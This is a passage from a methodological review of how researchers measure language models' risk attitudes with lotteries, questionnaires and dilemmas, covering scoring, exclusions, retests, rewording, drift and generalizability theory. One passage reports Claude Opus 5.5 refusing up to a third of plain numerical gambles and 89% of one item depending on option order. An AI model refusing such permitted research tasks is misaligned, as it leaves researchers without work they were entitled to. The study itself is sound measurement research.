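Other adaptations remove part of the original test on purpose. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players guess whether a coin is under a red or a blue box and bet a share of their score. The original offers the possible bets one after another, to test impulsiveness. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) showed all five bets at once, on the grounds that this kind of impulsiveness does not apply to language models. That is reasonable, but people's scores on the original may partly measure impulsiveness, which the models' scores do not.

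Kocielnik and colleagues also changed how they read the answer. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible continuation. Instead of letting the model answer many times and counting the results, the researchers read the probability of each permitted number directly. The card score is

score = ln P(more than 16 cards) − ln P(16 cards or fewer)

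If the model gives a 20% probability to numbers above 16 and 80% to the rest, the score is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. The score depends only on the total probability above 16, so a model that would almost certainly turn over 3 cards could score the same as one that would almost certainly turn over 15.

This method removes sampling noise, so the same prompt always gives the same score. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, no longer matters. But the method requires access to the probabilities, which Kocielnik and colleagues had because they used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also captures the answer before the model has written out any reasoning.

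The permitted answers may also be ones that the model rarely gives. The models assigned 98% of the probability to permitted answers on the card task but only 4% on the balloon task, because they rarely replied with a bare number. Kocielnik and colleagues say that comparisons within the balloon task are still sound. That may be true when the same model answers the same prompt under different conditions, but the score is weak evidence of how many pumps a model would choose if it could answer freely.

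### Fifty-four models and eight tests

Fish and colleagues used ladders in a much broader comparison of 54 models, giving each model eight tests. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026: 18 from OpenAI, nine each from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, six from Moonshot and three from xAI.

Two tests were surveys, the 30-item DOSPERT and a set of 53 other risk-related questions. Another two were sets of lotteries, one with small stakes and one with large. The remaining four used two collections of dilemmas. The researchers found 26 dilemmas in logs of real chatbot conversations, and 254 paid participants wrote the other 508 about their own lives. For each collection, a model wrote advice in one test and chose between two pieces of advice in the other.

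Fish and colleagues scored the written advice by having another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compare two answers at a time and judge which was riskier. They then used a statistical method to turn these comparisons into one score per model, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. The other test scored how strongly a model preferred Grok 4.20's advice, which tends to be risky, to GPT-5.6 Terra's, which tends to be safe. For comparison, 547 people took DOSPERT, the small lotteries and one of the dilemma tests.

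In the small lotteries, models chose between a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10 and a sure amount from $0 to $10. These lotteries hardly distinguished the models. Of the 29 models Fish and colleagues kept for their main analysis, 14 scored −0.017 to three decimal places.

An expected-value maximizer that takes the sure amount in a tie would score −0.017. The three lotteries are worth $2.50, $5 and $7.50 on average. With sure amounts in whole dollars, its switching points are $2.50, $4.50 and $7.50, so only the middle one differs from the lottery's average value. Fish and colleagues divide that difference of −$0.50 by the $10 prize to get −0.05, which averages to −0.017 over the three lotteries. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.016 across models and 0.159 across people, about ten times as large. Scores as close together as the models' can't rank them well, even if the scores are repeatable.

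Fish and colleagues needed stakes of $1,000 or more to separate the models. The large lotteries offer a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of $1,000, or a 1% chance of $10 million or $1 billion. On these, the 14 models that had tied ranged from −0.05 for Grok 4.3 to −0.44 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Besides having higher stakes, the large-stakes set includes long shots, which the small-stakes set does not, and divides the gap by the expected value instead of the prize, which makes the same gap look bigger. Its ladder for the 50% chance of $1,000 also stops at $500, the expected value, so it can't detect risk seeking on that lottery. The change of divisor can't explain why models with identical small-stakes scores scored differently at large stakes, because models with the same certainty equivalents would still get the same score. The long shots could explain part of the difference, since they make up two of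 the five large lotteries, so the higher stakes may not be the only cause. Nobody can pay participants sums this large, so there are no human scores from real stakes to compare with.

### Settings that change what the score measures

| Ladder | Gamble | Sure amounts | Runs per choice | Who receives the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikaelson and colleagues, tokens | 50% chance of 20, otherwise 0 | 5 to 15, in steps of 1 | 50 | The model |
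| Mikaelson and colleagues, dollars | Even odds of half or one and a half times the expected value, which runs from $10 to $10 million | 41 amounts between the two payoffs | 50 | The model |
| Fish and colleagues, small | 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10 | $0 to $10, in steps of $1 | 10 | A user asking for advice |
| Fish and colleagues, large | 20%, 50% or 80% chance of $1,000; 1% chance of $10 million or $1 billion | Up to the expected value or somewhat beyond | 10, or 30 for the long shots | A user asking for advice |

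The same model can get very different scores on different ladders. On the dollar gambles in Mikaelson and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had a premium of about zero at the lowest stakes and −8% at the highest, but its premium averaged −39% on the large lotteries in Fish and colleagues. Claude Opus 5's premium went from about −5% to −15% on the dollar gambles and averaged −43% on the large lotteries.

Several differences could explain this. The gambles in the first study always pay something, whereas those in the second often pay nothing. The first prompt also gives the model the gamble's expected value, which saves it the calculation and may lead it to use that number. The second prompt asks the model to advise a person. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most, but a developer shouldn't compare premiums from two ladders as if they were on the same scale.

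Mikaelson and colleagues tested one of these differences separately by changing who would receive the tokens. Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a human. Claude Opus 5 went from 9.10 to 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.50. The researchers prompted the models to estimate what the human would prefer, so the drops may partly reflect the models' estimates of human caution. A test of a model's choices for itself therefore doesn't replace a test of its advice.

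Stakes matter too, at least for the newer models. As the expected value rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5's premium went from about −10% to −24%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's premium changed in about the same way as Claude Opus 5's. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. A premium measured at $10 may therefore understate how cautious a model will be when managing a pension fund.

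Researchers can also show the model the whole ladder at once or one choice at a time, and can have it reason before answering or answer directly. In early OpenAI models, showing the whole ladder or having the model write out its reasoning moved scores closer to the expected value. This complicates comparisons with people, because the human participants in the study by Fish and colleagues saw whole ladders, while the models were given single choices.

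It is hard to use the same reasoning setting for every model. Fish and colleagues generally used medium reasoning effort, but some models did not reason, and several DeepSeek and Moonshot models had no medium setting. They also left temperature at each provider's default, which was 0.7 for the Grok models and 1.0 for most others. Lower temperatures make answers more repeatable, so one model can look more consistent than another only because its provider chose a lower default.

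### Models that drop out

A model can also fail to produce a usable score. Fish and colleagues excluded 25 of their 54 models. To be included, a model had to correctly answer at least 95% of a set of economic reasoning questions about risk and be consistent on every kind of test. For example, its lottery answers had to come close to a single switch from the gamble to the sure amount. The researchers describe these cutoffs as lenient and acknowledge that there is no standard for setting them.

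Comparing the full list of models with those that remained shows that the exclusions removed 12 of the 15 DeepSeek and Moonshot models and 13 of the 39 from the four American companies. Many of the other excluded models were small or cheap versions, such as GPT-5 nano and all three Gemini Flash-Lite models, but Claude Sonnet 5 was also excluded. More capable models tended to be more consistent on all eight tests, so the remaining group is more capable than the original.

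The clean-switch rule may also remove models whose preferences are stable. People usually shift from the gamble to the sure amount gradually, and a model that did the same could fail the check. Mikaelson and colleagues found gradual switching in several conditions for Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The first two come from Moonshot and DeepSeek, so part of what Fish and colleagues screened out as noise may have been gradual switching.

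Mikaelson and colleagues left out individual results when a model's answers did not produce a usable curve. In one condition, Qwen3-8B's certainty equivalent appeared to move by more than 4 tokens, the largest shift in that experiment. They omitted this result because the model's rate of choosing the sure amount did not rise steadily as that amount increased, so the fitted switching point meant little.

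Refusals are harder to deal with. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues excluded it from their analysis, although Claude Opus 5 had refused none of its 17,750 calls. One item offered the model a choice between a fixed share of decisions that it could make without human review and a gamble on a larger or smaller share. Opus 5.5 refused this item 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Even on purely numerical gambles, it refused up to a third of calls.

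The refusals in Mikaelson and colleagues' study don't appear to show extreme caution, although the researchers at one point describe the model as more extremely risk-averse. The options were the same in both orders, so a dislike of the gamble can't explain the jump in refusals from 1% to 89%. The researchers suggest that the model was reacting to the wording. The refusals also came from a safety filter that gave no reasons.

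Scoring only the non-refusals doesn't work either. If each order got the same number of calls, about nine in ten of the remaining answers to that item would come from prompts with the sure option first, so counterbalancing would no longer cancel out a preference for the first option.

Exclusions can also make a test look more reliable than it is. Suppose the true scores of a group of models have a variance of 4, and the error variance is 1 for half the models and 7 for the other half. The average error variance is 4, so reliability is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. If a researcher drops the noisy half, reliability rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, although the test is the same.

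Excluding models that fail the checks can instead bias the reliability estimate downward if the remaining models are more alike, because reliability falls when subjects differ less from one another. Either way, a coefficient calculated from the 29 models in Fish and colleagues' study would apply only to models that pass the same checks. Two of the seven newer models they tested afterwards, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed them.

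## Repeating and rewording the task

Even a model that passes every screening check may get a different score the next time a researcher tests it. Its output is partly random, the researcher may word the gamble differently, and its developer may have changed the model in the meantime. Running one prompt fifty times in a row measures only the random variation.

### What counts as a retest

For a model, a retest can mean several things.

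| What the researcher does | What can differ from the first test | Closest equivalent in people |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same prompt again | The random choice of words | Asking again a moment later, if the person had forgotten the first time |
| Starts a new session | Also the server and, in a chat product, hidden instructions | Asking again the same day in another room |
| Returns at a later date | Also any change the company has made without announcing it | An ordinary retest after some weeks |
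| Tests a new version | The model itself | Testing a different person with a similar upbringing |

Repeating the task at a later date comes closest to a human retest, because the model may have changed in ways the researcher can't see. This only applies to models that a company runs on its own servers. A downloaded open model stays the same, so waiting a month adds nothing.

Researchers often measure test-retest reliability in models by repeating the task immediately. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) defends this practice, arguing that a two-week wait, which is common in human studies, does nothing to control the effects of prompts and randomness. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) instead defines test-retest reliability for models as stability across sessions or time intervals, with the model version and settings unchanged. A high test-retest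 figure for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what changed between the tests.

Repeating a task at temperature zero tests almost nothing, because the model always writes the most probable next word. Suppose one model would normally choose the sure amount in 51% of runs and another in 99%. If both answer directly with a letter, both will choose the sure amount every time at temperature zero. Fifty repeats would make them look equally reliable and equally cautious, although the first is close to indifferent.

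Repeated runs may differ even at temperature zero. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, cites tests in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between such runs. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists rounding in the computer's arithmetic and unannounced updates among the possible causes. This variation comes from the provider's systems and doesn't reflect how the model treats risk. Researchers are also losing the option of using temperature zero, since many recent models don't accept a temperature setting, as Fish and colleagues note.

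### Four current models on one gamble

Mikaelson and colleagues repeated and reworded the choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They varied six things:

- the response format (a letter, JSON or free-form text)
- the order of the two options
- whether the model saw all eleven sure amounts together or one at a time
- whether it wrote out its reasoning before answering
- the wording of the prompt, in 37 versions that kept the same information
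- an added sentence, in 31 versions, that was true or irrelevant but might sway a model without a settled preference

One of the added sentences said that a financial advisor would review the model's answer. Whether this should affect the model's choice is debatable, because people may reasonably choose differently when someone will check their decision.

The researchers tested four current models on everything except the reasoning instruction, because several of them always reason. They measured run-to-run variation as the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent, and all other variation as the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents. The table shows the results in tokens. For the wordings and added sentences, it excludes the 20% of versions with the most extreme results.

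| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (run to run) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Higher numbers mean less stability, so Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models on every measure. Mikaelson and colleagues write the opposite, that Opus 5 is "substantially more stable than the other models". This appears to be a mistake, probably caused by their labeling these measures of instability "stability".

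Showing Opus 5 the sure amounts together instead of separately moved its certainty equivalent by about 15% of the gamble's expected value. This was more than the 1.12-token shift when the tokens went to a human instead of to the model. Reversing the order of the options moved it by almost a token, so using only one order would noticeably change the score.

More runs would not remove the shifts in the table. The run-to-run figure of 0.312 is probably the standard deviation between single passes through the ladder. In a similar test, Mikaelson and colleagues report a certainty equivalent for Opus 5 with a 95% interval of 8.96 to 9.20, which implies a standard error of about 0.06. Averaging 50 passes with a standard deviation of 0.312 gives a similar error of 0.312/√50, or 0.04. The shifts are roughly 10 to 30 times as large, so they are real effects of how the researchers asked the question.

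The zeros in the table don't rule out small shifts, because the ladder moves in steps of a whole token. A model that switches cleanly between 9 and 10 gets the same score whether its true point of indifference is 9.1 or 9.9, so rewording could move that point by most of a token without changing the score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash both switched between 9 and 10 when they chose for themselves, so a finer ladder would be a stricter test for them.

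This was also a single gamble with small stakes and easy arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues found much larger shifts in some realistic scenarios where models tended to be risk-averse. In three scenarios where the bad outcome was a lower amount, such as less revenue, changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 15% to 24% of the distance between the worst and best payoffs. On the 20-token gamble, that would be 3 to 5 tokens. In three matched scenarios where the bad outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as a bridge closure, the shift was only 1% to 6%. The larger figures may overstate the problem, because in some scenarios most of the shift came from adding an instruction to maximize the amount, which changes the task.

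### Five generations of OpenAI models

Mikaelson and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI models from five generations (GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6), each in nano, mini and full size, to see how stability has changed over time. The researchers varied response format, option order, presentation and prompted reasoning, but not the text of the gamble. The models did not reason outside their visible answers.

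Newer and larger models were generally more stable from run to run and across formats, with some exceptions among the smaller models. For example, run-to-run variation did not fall between GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 mini. As the scores became more stable, they also moved toward the expected value, possibly because newer models are more likely to calculate it.

Risk scores changed so much between versions that one version's score was a poor guide to the next, at least until the models converged. The full-size model's certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. The mini model's rose from 7.23 in GPT-4 to 10.02 in GPT-4.1, which moved its risk premium from −28% to roughly zero. The nano model's first fell, from 8.97 in GPT-4 to 7.06 in GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within about half a token of neutral.

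### Separating the estimate from the decision

In most real decisions, a model has to judge the risk before it decides what to do, and either step can vary between runs. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) measured the two steps separately. The researchers gave six models three kinds of task: flying a drone near obstacles, judging how urgently a patient needs care, and investing in a simulated market. In each task, the model estimated the risk and then chose from options ordered from cautious to bold. The researchers repeated each condition 30 times and reset the model's memory between runs.

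For the estimates, they reported the relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For the decisions, they grouped runs in which a model had made similar estimates and calculated how often it chose its most common option. The figures below are averages over the three tasks.

| Model | Relative standard deviation of risk estimates | Share of most common decision |
|---|---|---|
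| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 96.3% |

Qwen3-Max had the least consistent risk estimates but the second most consistent decisions. It responded steadily to a given level of estimated risk. Most of the variation in its estimates came from the drone task, where the relative standard deviation was 51.6%. Grok 4 was inconsistent in both its estimates and its decisions, and in the patient task it chose its most common option only 66% of the time.

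The first column measures variation in risk perception rather than in risk attitude. It also depends on the mean estimate. A standard deviation of 0.05 is 10% of a mean of 0.5 but 50% of a mean of 0.1, so a model that gives low risk estimates can look erratic. The second column comes closer to measuring risk propensity, but a model that always chose the same option would score 100% without responding to risk at all. Both columns come from repeats of identical conditions, so they don't measure the effect of rewording.

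### Whether more capable models are more consistent

Fish and colleagues compared the consistency of 52 models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. On questionnaires, they defined consistency as how little a model's answers varied over ten repeats. On lotteries, it was how closely the model's choices fit a single switch from the gamble to the sure amount, or at least a steady shift toward the sure amount. On dilemmas, it was how often another model judged two of the tested model's answers equally risky.

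More capable models were more consistent on all eight tests, although the evidence was weaker for the small-stakes lotteries (p < 0.10) than for the other seven (p < 0.05). More reasoning also seemed to help, since questionnaire scores predicted the riskiness of a model's advice more strongly when Fish and colleagues raised the reasoning setting. That is only indirect evidence of consistency, because a correlation can rise for other reasons. The researchers note that an earlier study of safety-related tasks reached the opposite conclusion.

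In that study, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and safety questionnaires. They found that models became more "incoherent" the longer they reasoned, and that larger models were sometimes more incoherent than smaller ones. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

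Bias is the part of a model's error that stays consistent across runs, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. One measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error.

Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise while the model becomes more consistent. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4 would have an incoherence of 4/10, or 40%. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 would have an incoherence of 2/3, or 67%, even though its variance is half as large. Fish and colleagues measured something closer to the variance alone. The ratio cannot be calculated for a risk preference, because measuring bias requires a right answer.

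Question difficulty explains more of the disagreement. Hägele and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the trend for hard questions was noisy. A choice between a sure $4 and a 50% chance of $10 is easy for a capable model.

Hägele and colleagues also roughly agree with Fish and colleagues on the effect of a larger reasoning budget. Both studies varied the budget, and Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence fell slightly with a larger one for every model except Sonnet 4. Their result that seems to conflict comes from a different comparison. They split the runs of each science question by length and found more incoherence in the longer half, at about the same accuracy, so a model's answers were more scattered when it happened to reason for longer than usual.

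Hägele and colleagues found that the content of models' answers to open-ended safety questions varied more on questions that led the models to reason for longer. This compares different questions, so it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the variation. But it suggests that a model with perfectly repeatable lottery choices could still act erratically on a long task, and a developer would have to repeat the long task to find out.

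### Questionnaires repeat well under fixed conditions

Tests of personality and mental health show a similar gap between repeating and rewording. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.965 between runs for every trait it measured. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites retest correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for people taking an established personality questionnaire. The models were not necessarily more stable than people, since only the people had eight weeks to change between tests.

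In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire in 50 separate conversations. For five of six models, scores varied by only 2% to 4% of their average. But nine neutral exchanges within a conversation raised the scores of four of five models. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that personality scores barely changed over five neutral runs but shifted when the prompt described a location or event. The shifts were largest in some systems that combine models into agents. A developer who plans to use a model in long conversations should therefore also give it the risk task partway through one.

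Alternative versions of a test have produced less agreement. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a 2023 study that gave 12 models an anxiety test in alternate forms and with shuffled answer options, and found acceptable reliability for only six. Those models are now old, but the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) also found mixed results that depended on the trait, format, prompt and model.

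### The same model on a later date

The best evidence on drift comes from other kinds of judgment. Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The configurations were Mistral, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, all used through ordinary chat interfaces. Scores from two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average.

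Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this mostly to the order of the items, which changed daily but stayed the same within a day. Except for Mistral, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points over the next 24 days, so item order may have affected scores more than the passage of time did.

But some models also changed suddenly, without a clear announcement from the companies. Mistral moved the account to a new interface on September 27, and the chatbot's confidence ratings fell by about one point out of five and stayed there. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave neutral scores of zero far more often, 8% of the time at one effort setting and 14% at the other, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. Sonnet 5 also changed for six days, during which it reported a different training cutoff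 date. A researcher who ran a risk test on one of those days could have measured a temporary state.

Researchers who use an API can request a fixed model version, but the model may still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model that changed between June and August under the same fixed version. One part of the measured bias halved while another stayed the same, so a single overall score could have missed the change. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs, and in the later configuration it always did.

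*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more extreme case. With a fixed version of GPT-4o as the evaluator, an experiment on self-adapting agents gave an average effect of 1.18 over eight runs in May. In June, with the same protocol and requested version, the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper attributes the change to a silent update. That may be right, but a software fault could also produce exactly zero every time.

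To tell drift from noise, a researcher first needs to know how much an unchanged model's score varies. Kaplan (2026) measured this with what he calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He asked each version of two small open models every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. On questions about self-interest, the sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so any smaller difference between two dates would be weak evidence of drift.

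Kaplan's results also show why the reasoning setting has to stay the same. He trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was 75% harmful and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. The two gave acceptable answers about self-interest almost equally often with reasoning on, but the model trained on mostly harmful advice did so 30 percentage points less often than the other when reasoning was off. A company that turns off reasoning to save money may therefore be using a model in a setting where nobody has tested its behavior.

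### A minimum protocol

A researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between more runs and more wordings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies generalizability theory, a statistical method for working out how far a score depends on the conditions of the test. It points out that agreement between runs of one prompt supports conclusions about that prompt and that model only. If a researcher averages a score over w wordings with r runs each, the error variance is

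wording variance / w + run variance / (w × r)

If Opus 5's scores across wordings follow a bell curve, the gap of 0.860 tokens implies a standard deviation of about 0.34, compared with 0.31 between runs.

| Design | Passes through the ladder | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 runs | 100 | 0.34 tokens |
| 1 wording, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 0.34 tokens |
| 10 wordings, 10 runs each | 100 | 0.11 tokens |

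With one wording, even ten times as many runs make no visible difference. A reasonable minimum is therefore ten wordings with ten runs each, five in each option order. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which a test detects 80% of the time. Here that is about 0.3 tokens, so the design could distinguish a model like Opus 5 from a fixed benchmark if its score differed from the benchmark by at least 3% of the expected value. One of the wordings should get at least 30 runs, the number Hägele and colleagues found sufficient for a stable estimate of variance. The ladder's steps also need to be smaller than the differences the researcher wants to detect.

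Averaging makes sense for wordings that ask the same question equally well. It makes less sense for presentation and response format, where an average for Opus 5 would not describe its behavior in either version. The researcher should choose the format closest to the intended use and report separately how much the score changes in another format. The same applies to reasoning settings. Temperature should match the intended use and not be zero.

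The researcher should run the whole set twice on the same day, as a null test, and again some weeks later. Using the same wordings each time means their effects largely cancel when the researcher compares the dates. The report should give the score for each wording, the spread between runs and the spread between wordings as separate figures, along with the number of refusals and unusable curves. It should also record the exact model version, the dates, the reasoning and temperature settings, and whether the researcher used a chat product or an API. The researcher should repeat the full procedure for each new version of the model, since GPT-4 mini and GPT-4.1 mini scored almost three tokens apart on the same gamble.

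## Whether scores separate one model from another

Even a very repeatable test can't rank models unless their scores differ by more than the noise. The reliability paradox in studies of people has the same cause, but the problem can be worse with language models because they barely differ on some risk tasks.

### The same noise with a smaller spread

On the small-stakes lotteries that Fish and colleagues used, scores had a standard deviation of 0.159 across 547 people and 0.016 across 29 models. Suppose that both figures are true spreads, free of noise, and that a single run of the test has an error of 0.05 (an invented figure). Squaring these figures gives the variances in the reliability formula:

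people: 0.159² / (0.159² + 0.05²) = 0.0253 / 0.0278 = 0.91

models: 0.016² / (0.016² + 0.05²) = 0.000256 / 0.002756 = 0.09

Averaging several runs divides the error variance by the number of runs, so ten runs raise the models' figure to about 0.51 and 100 runs to about 0.91.

An error of 0.05 is probably an overestimate for current models. Mikaelson and colleagues measured run-to-run variation in four of them and found at most 0.312 tokens on a 20-token prize, or about 0.016 of the prize. With that much noise, a single run would have a reliability of about 0.5.

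More runs would reduce noise but would be unlikely to separate the 14 models with identical small-stakes scores, which account for 91 of the 406 possible pairs. The most and least cautious models differ by only 0.08, or 80 cents on a $10 prize, so even a very reliable ranking might have little practical use.

The DOSPERT questionnaire separates models better. Its scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, have a standard deviation of 0.31 across models and 0.72 across people. Fish and colleagues kept only models whose answers to a question varied between runs by an average of no more than 12% of the scale's length. If errors on the 30 questions are independent, a model at that limit has an error of about 0.12 × 6/√30, or 0.13, in its overall score. One run then has a reliability of about 0.85, and the average of ten runs has a reliability of about 0.98. These figures don't include the effect of rewording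 the questionnaire.

Models also differ less than people on some personality tests. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that models' scores for traits including conscientiousness and emotional stability were generally higher than people's and closer together.

### Comparing models that are alike

Reliability also depends on which models a researcher compares. The seven Claude models in the main analysis by Fish and colleagues score between 2.84 and 3.16 on DOSPERT, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. With the same error of 0.13, the reliability of one run is about 0.42 for these seven models and 0.85 for all 29. Someone choosing between two Claude versions therefore needs a more precise test than someone comparing Claude with Gemini.

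A test can separate models less well when they are similar to each other, a problem psychometricians call range restriction. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this in tests where AI judges rate the quality of models' answers. On one set of questions, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in scores across a broad range of systems, but only 1.9% across ten current frontier models. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat questions, the share fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. On Arena-Hard, it fell from 19.2% to 15.7%, so that set still separated the frontier models well. These tests don't measure risk, but they show that a test can separate a mixed group of models and fail to separate the ones buyers are choosing between.

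Range restriction weakens correlations too. If a risk score correlates at 0.5 with some behavior across a broad group of models, the correlation falls to about 0.28 in a group whose scores are half as spread out, assuming the underlying relationship and the scatter around it stay the same.

One remedy is to choose questions on which models differ. Fish and colleagues did this by raising the stakes of their lotteries, and Anand did it systematically by keeping the questions with the largest differences between systems. Anand's selection increased the variance between systems about tenfold compared with MT-Bench, but it also made the ranking of systems vary more from question to question, which cancels part of the gain. Researchers who select lotteries this way should test them on models not used in the selection, since some lotteries will separate the original models by luck.

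### Why more runs stop helping

Generalizability theory, which the previous section used for the error in one model's score, can also show how well a test ranks several models. It splits each score into parts:

score = overall average + model + wording + (model × wording) + run

The model × wording part is an interaction, which is present when a wording makes some models more cautious and others bolder. The table continues the example with an invented interaction of 0.03.

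| Component | What it means | Variance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models take more risk than others on average | 0.016² = 0.000256 |
| Wording | Some wordings make every model more cautious | Cancels in a ranking |
| Model × wording | A wording affects some models differently from others | 0.03² = 0.0009 |
| Run | A model answers the same prompt differently each time | 0.05² = 0.0025 |

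There is no separate model × run component, because the seventh run of one model has nothing in common with the seventh run of another. The run component therefore includes all the remaining noise. With w wordings and r runs of each,

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × wording)/w + V(run)/(w × r)]

where V stands for variance. The number of runs appears only in the last term. With one wording and unlimited runs, that term disappears and the reliability is 0.000256/(0.000256 + 0.0009), or about 0.22. No number of runs can raise it further.

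The next table also gives the smallest difference between two models that would be statistically significant. Anand calculates it as 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), where the error variance is the sum of the last two terms in the formula's denominator.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Total runs | Reliability | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.162 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.094 |
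| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.22 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.016 |

The 29 models differ by at most 0.08, so in this example 100 runs of one wording could not separate the boldest model from the most cautious. Spreading the 100 runs over 100 wordings could separate many of the models. But writing 100 equivalent wordings takes work, and with only one run of each, the researcher can't tell run noise from the interaction. Eighteen wordings with ten runs each would be enough for a reliability of 0.8, a common minimum.

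A researcher who used only one wording would not notice the problem. In the example, two separate sets of 100 runs on that wording would give scores that correlate at about 0.98 across models, so the ranking would look almost perfectly reliable even though most of it would come from how the models react to that wording. It would also predict poorly, because a reliability of 0.22 limits its correlation with anything else to about √0.22, or 0.47.

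The wording component cancels only if every model gets the same wordings and the aim is to rank the models. It counts as error when the level of the score matters, for example when a developer wants to know if a model is close to risk-neutral. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* uses separate coefficients for ranking models and for measuring the level of a score. A test on which all models score alike may still be good enough for checking one model against a fixed standard.

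These variances are hard to estimate from a few wordings or models. In a simulated example in the same tutorial, four wordings gave an estimated wording variance of 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The tutorial recommends six to ten wordings. Anand found that the variance between systems was the least certain component even with 42 systems, so Anand prefers to report the smallest significant difference, which doesn't depend on that variance.

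Caching can also hide the noise. In Anand's study, the service that relayed requests at first returned a stored copy of the earlier reply for 99.8% of repeated calls, so run-to-run error appeared to be zero until Anand noticed that the replies had the same identifiers.

### How much models differ in practice

The interaction of 0.03 is invented, but other studies have found real noise of comparable importance. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from a cultural values survey. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across runs to the standard deviation across 30 prompts, then divided the sum by the spread between models. That sum exceeded the spread in 49 of 117 cases, and was more than five times as large in the worst case.

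That method somewhat overstates the noise, because independent errors partly cancel and their standard deviations don't simply add. The prompts also ranged in tone from friendly to combative, so they differed by more than neutral rewording. Most of the models were small, but GPT-4o exceeded the limit on six of the ten questions.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated the risk attitudes of 12 models from an investment task. All were risk-averse, to different degrees, but the estimated preferences changed with the prompt. A ranking from one version of the task might therefore not hold in another.

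Models differ clearly on other tests. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed 41% of the variance in originality to the choice of model, 36% to the prompt and 11% to variation between samples from the same model. A narrow spread of scores on small lotteries is therefore specific to those lotteries and doesn't show that all models are alike.

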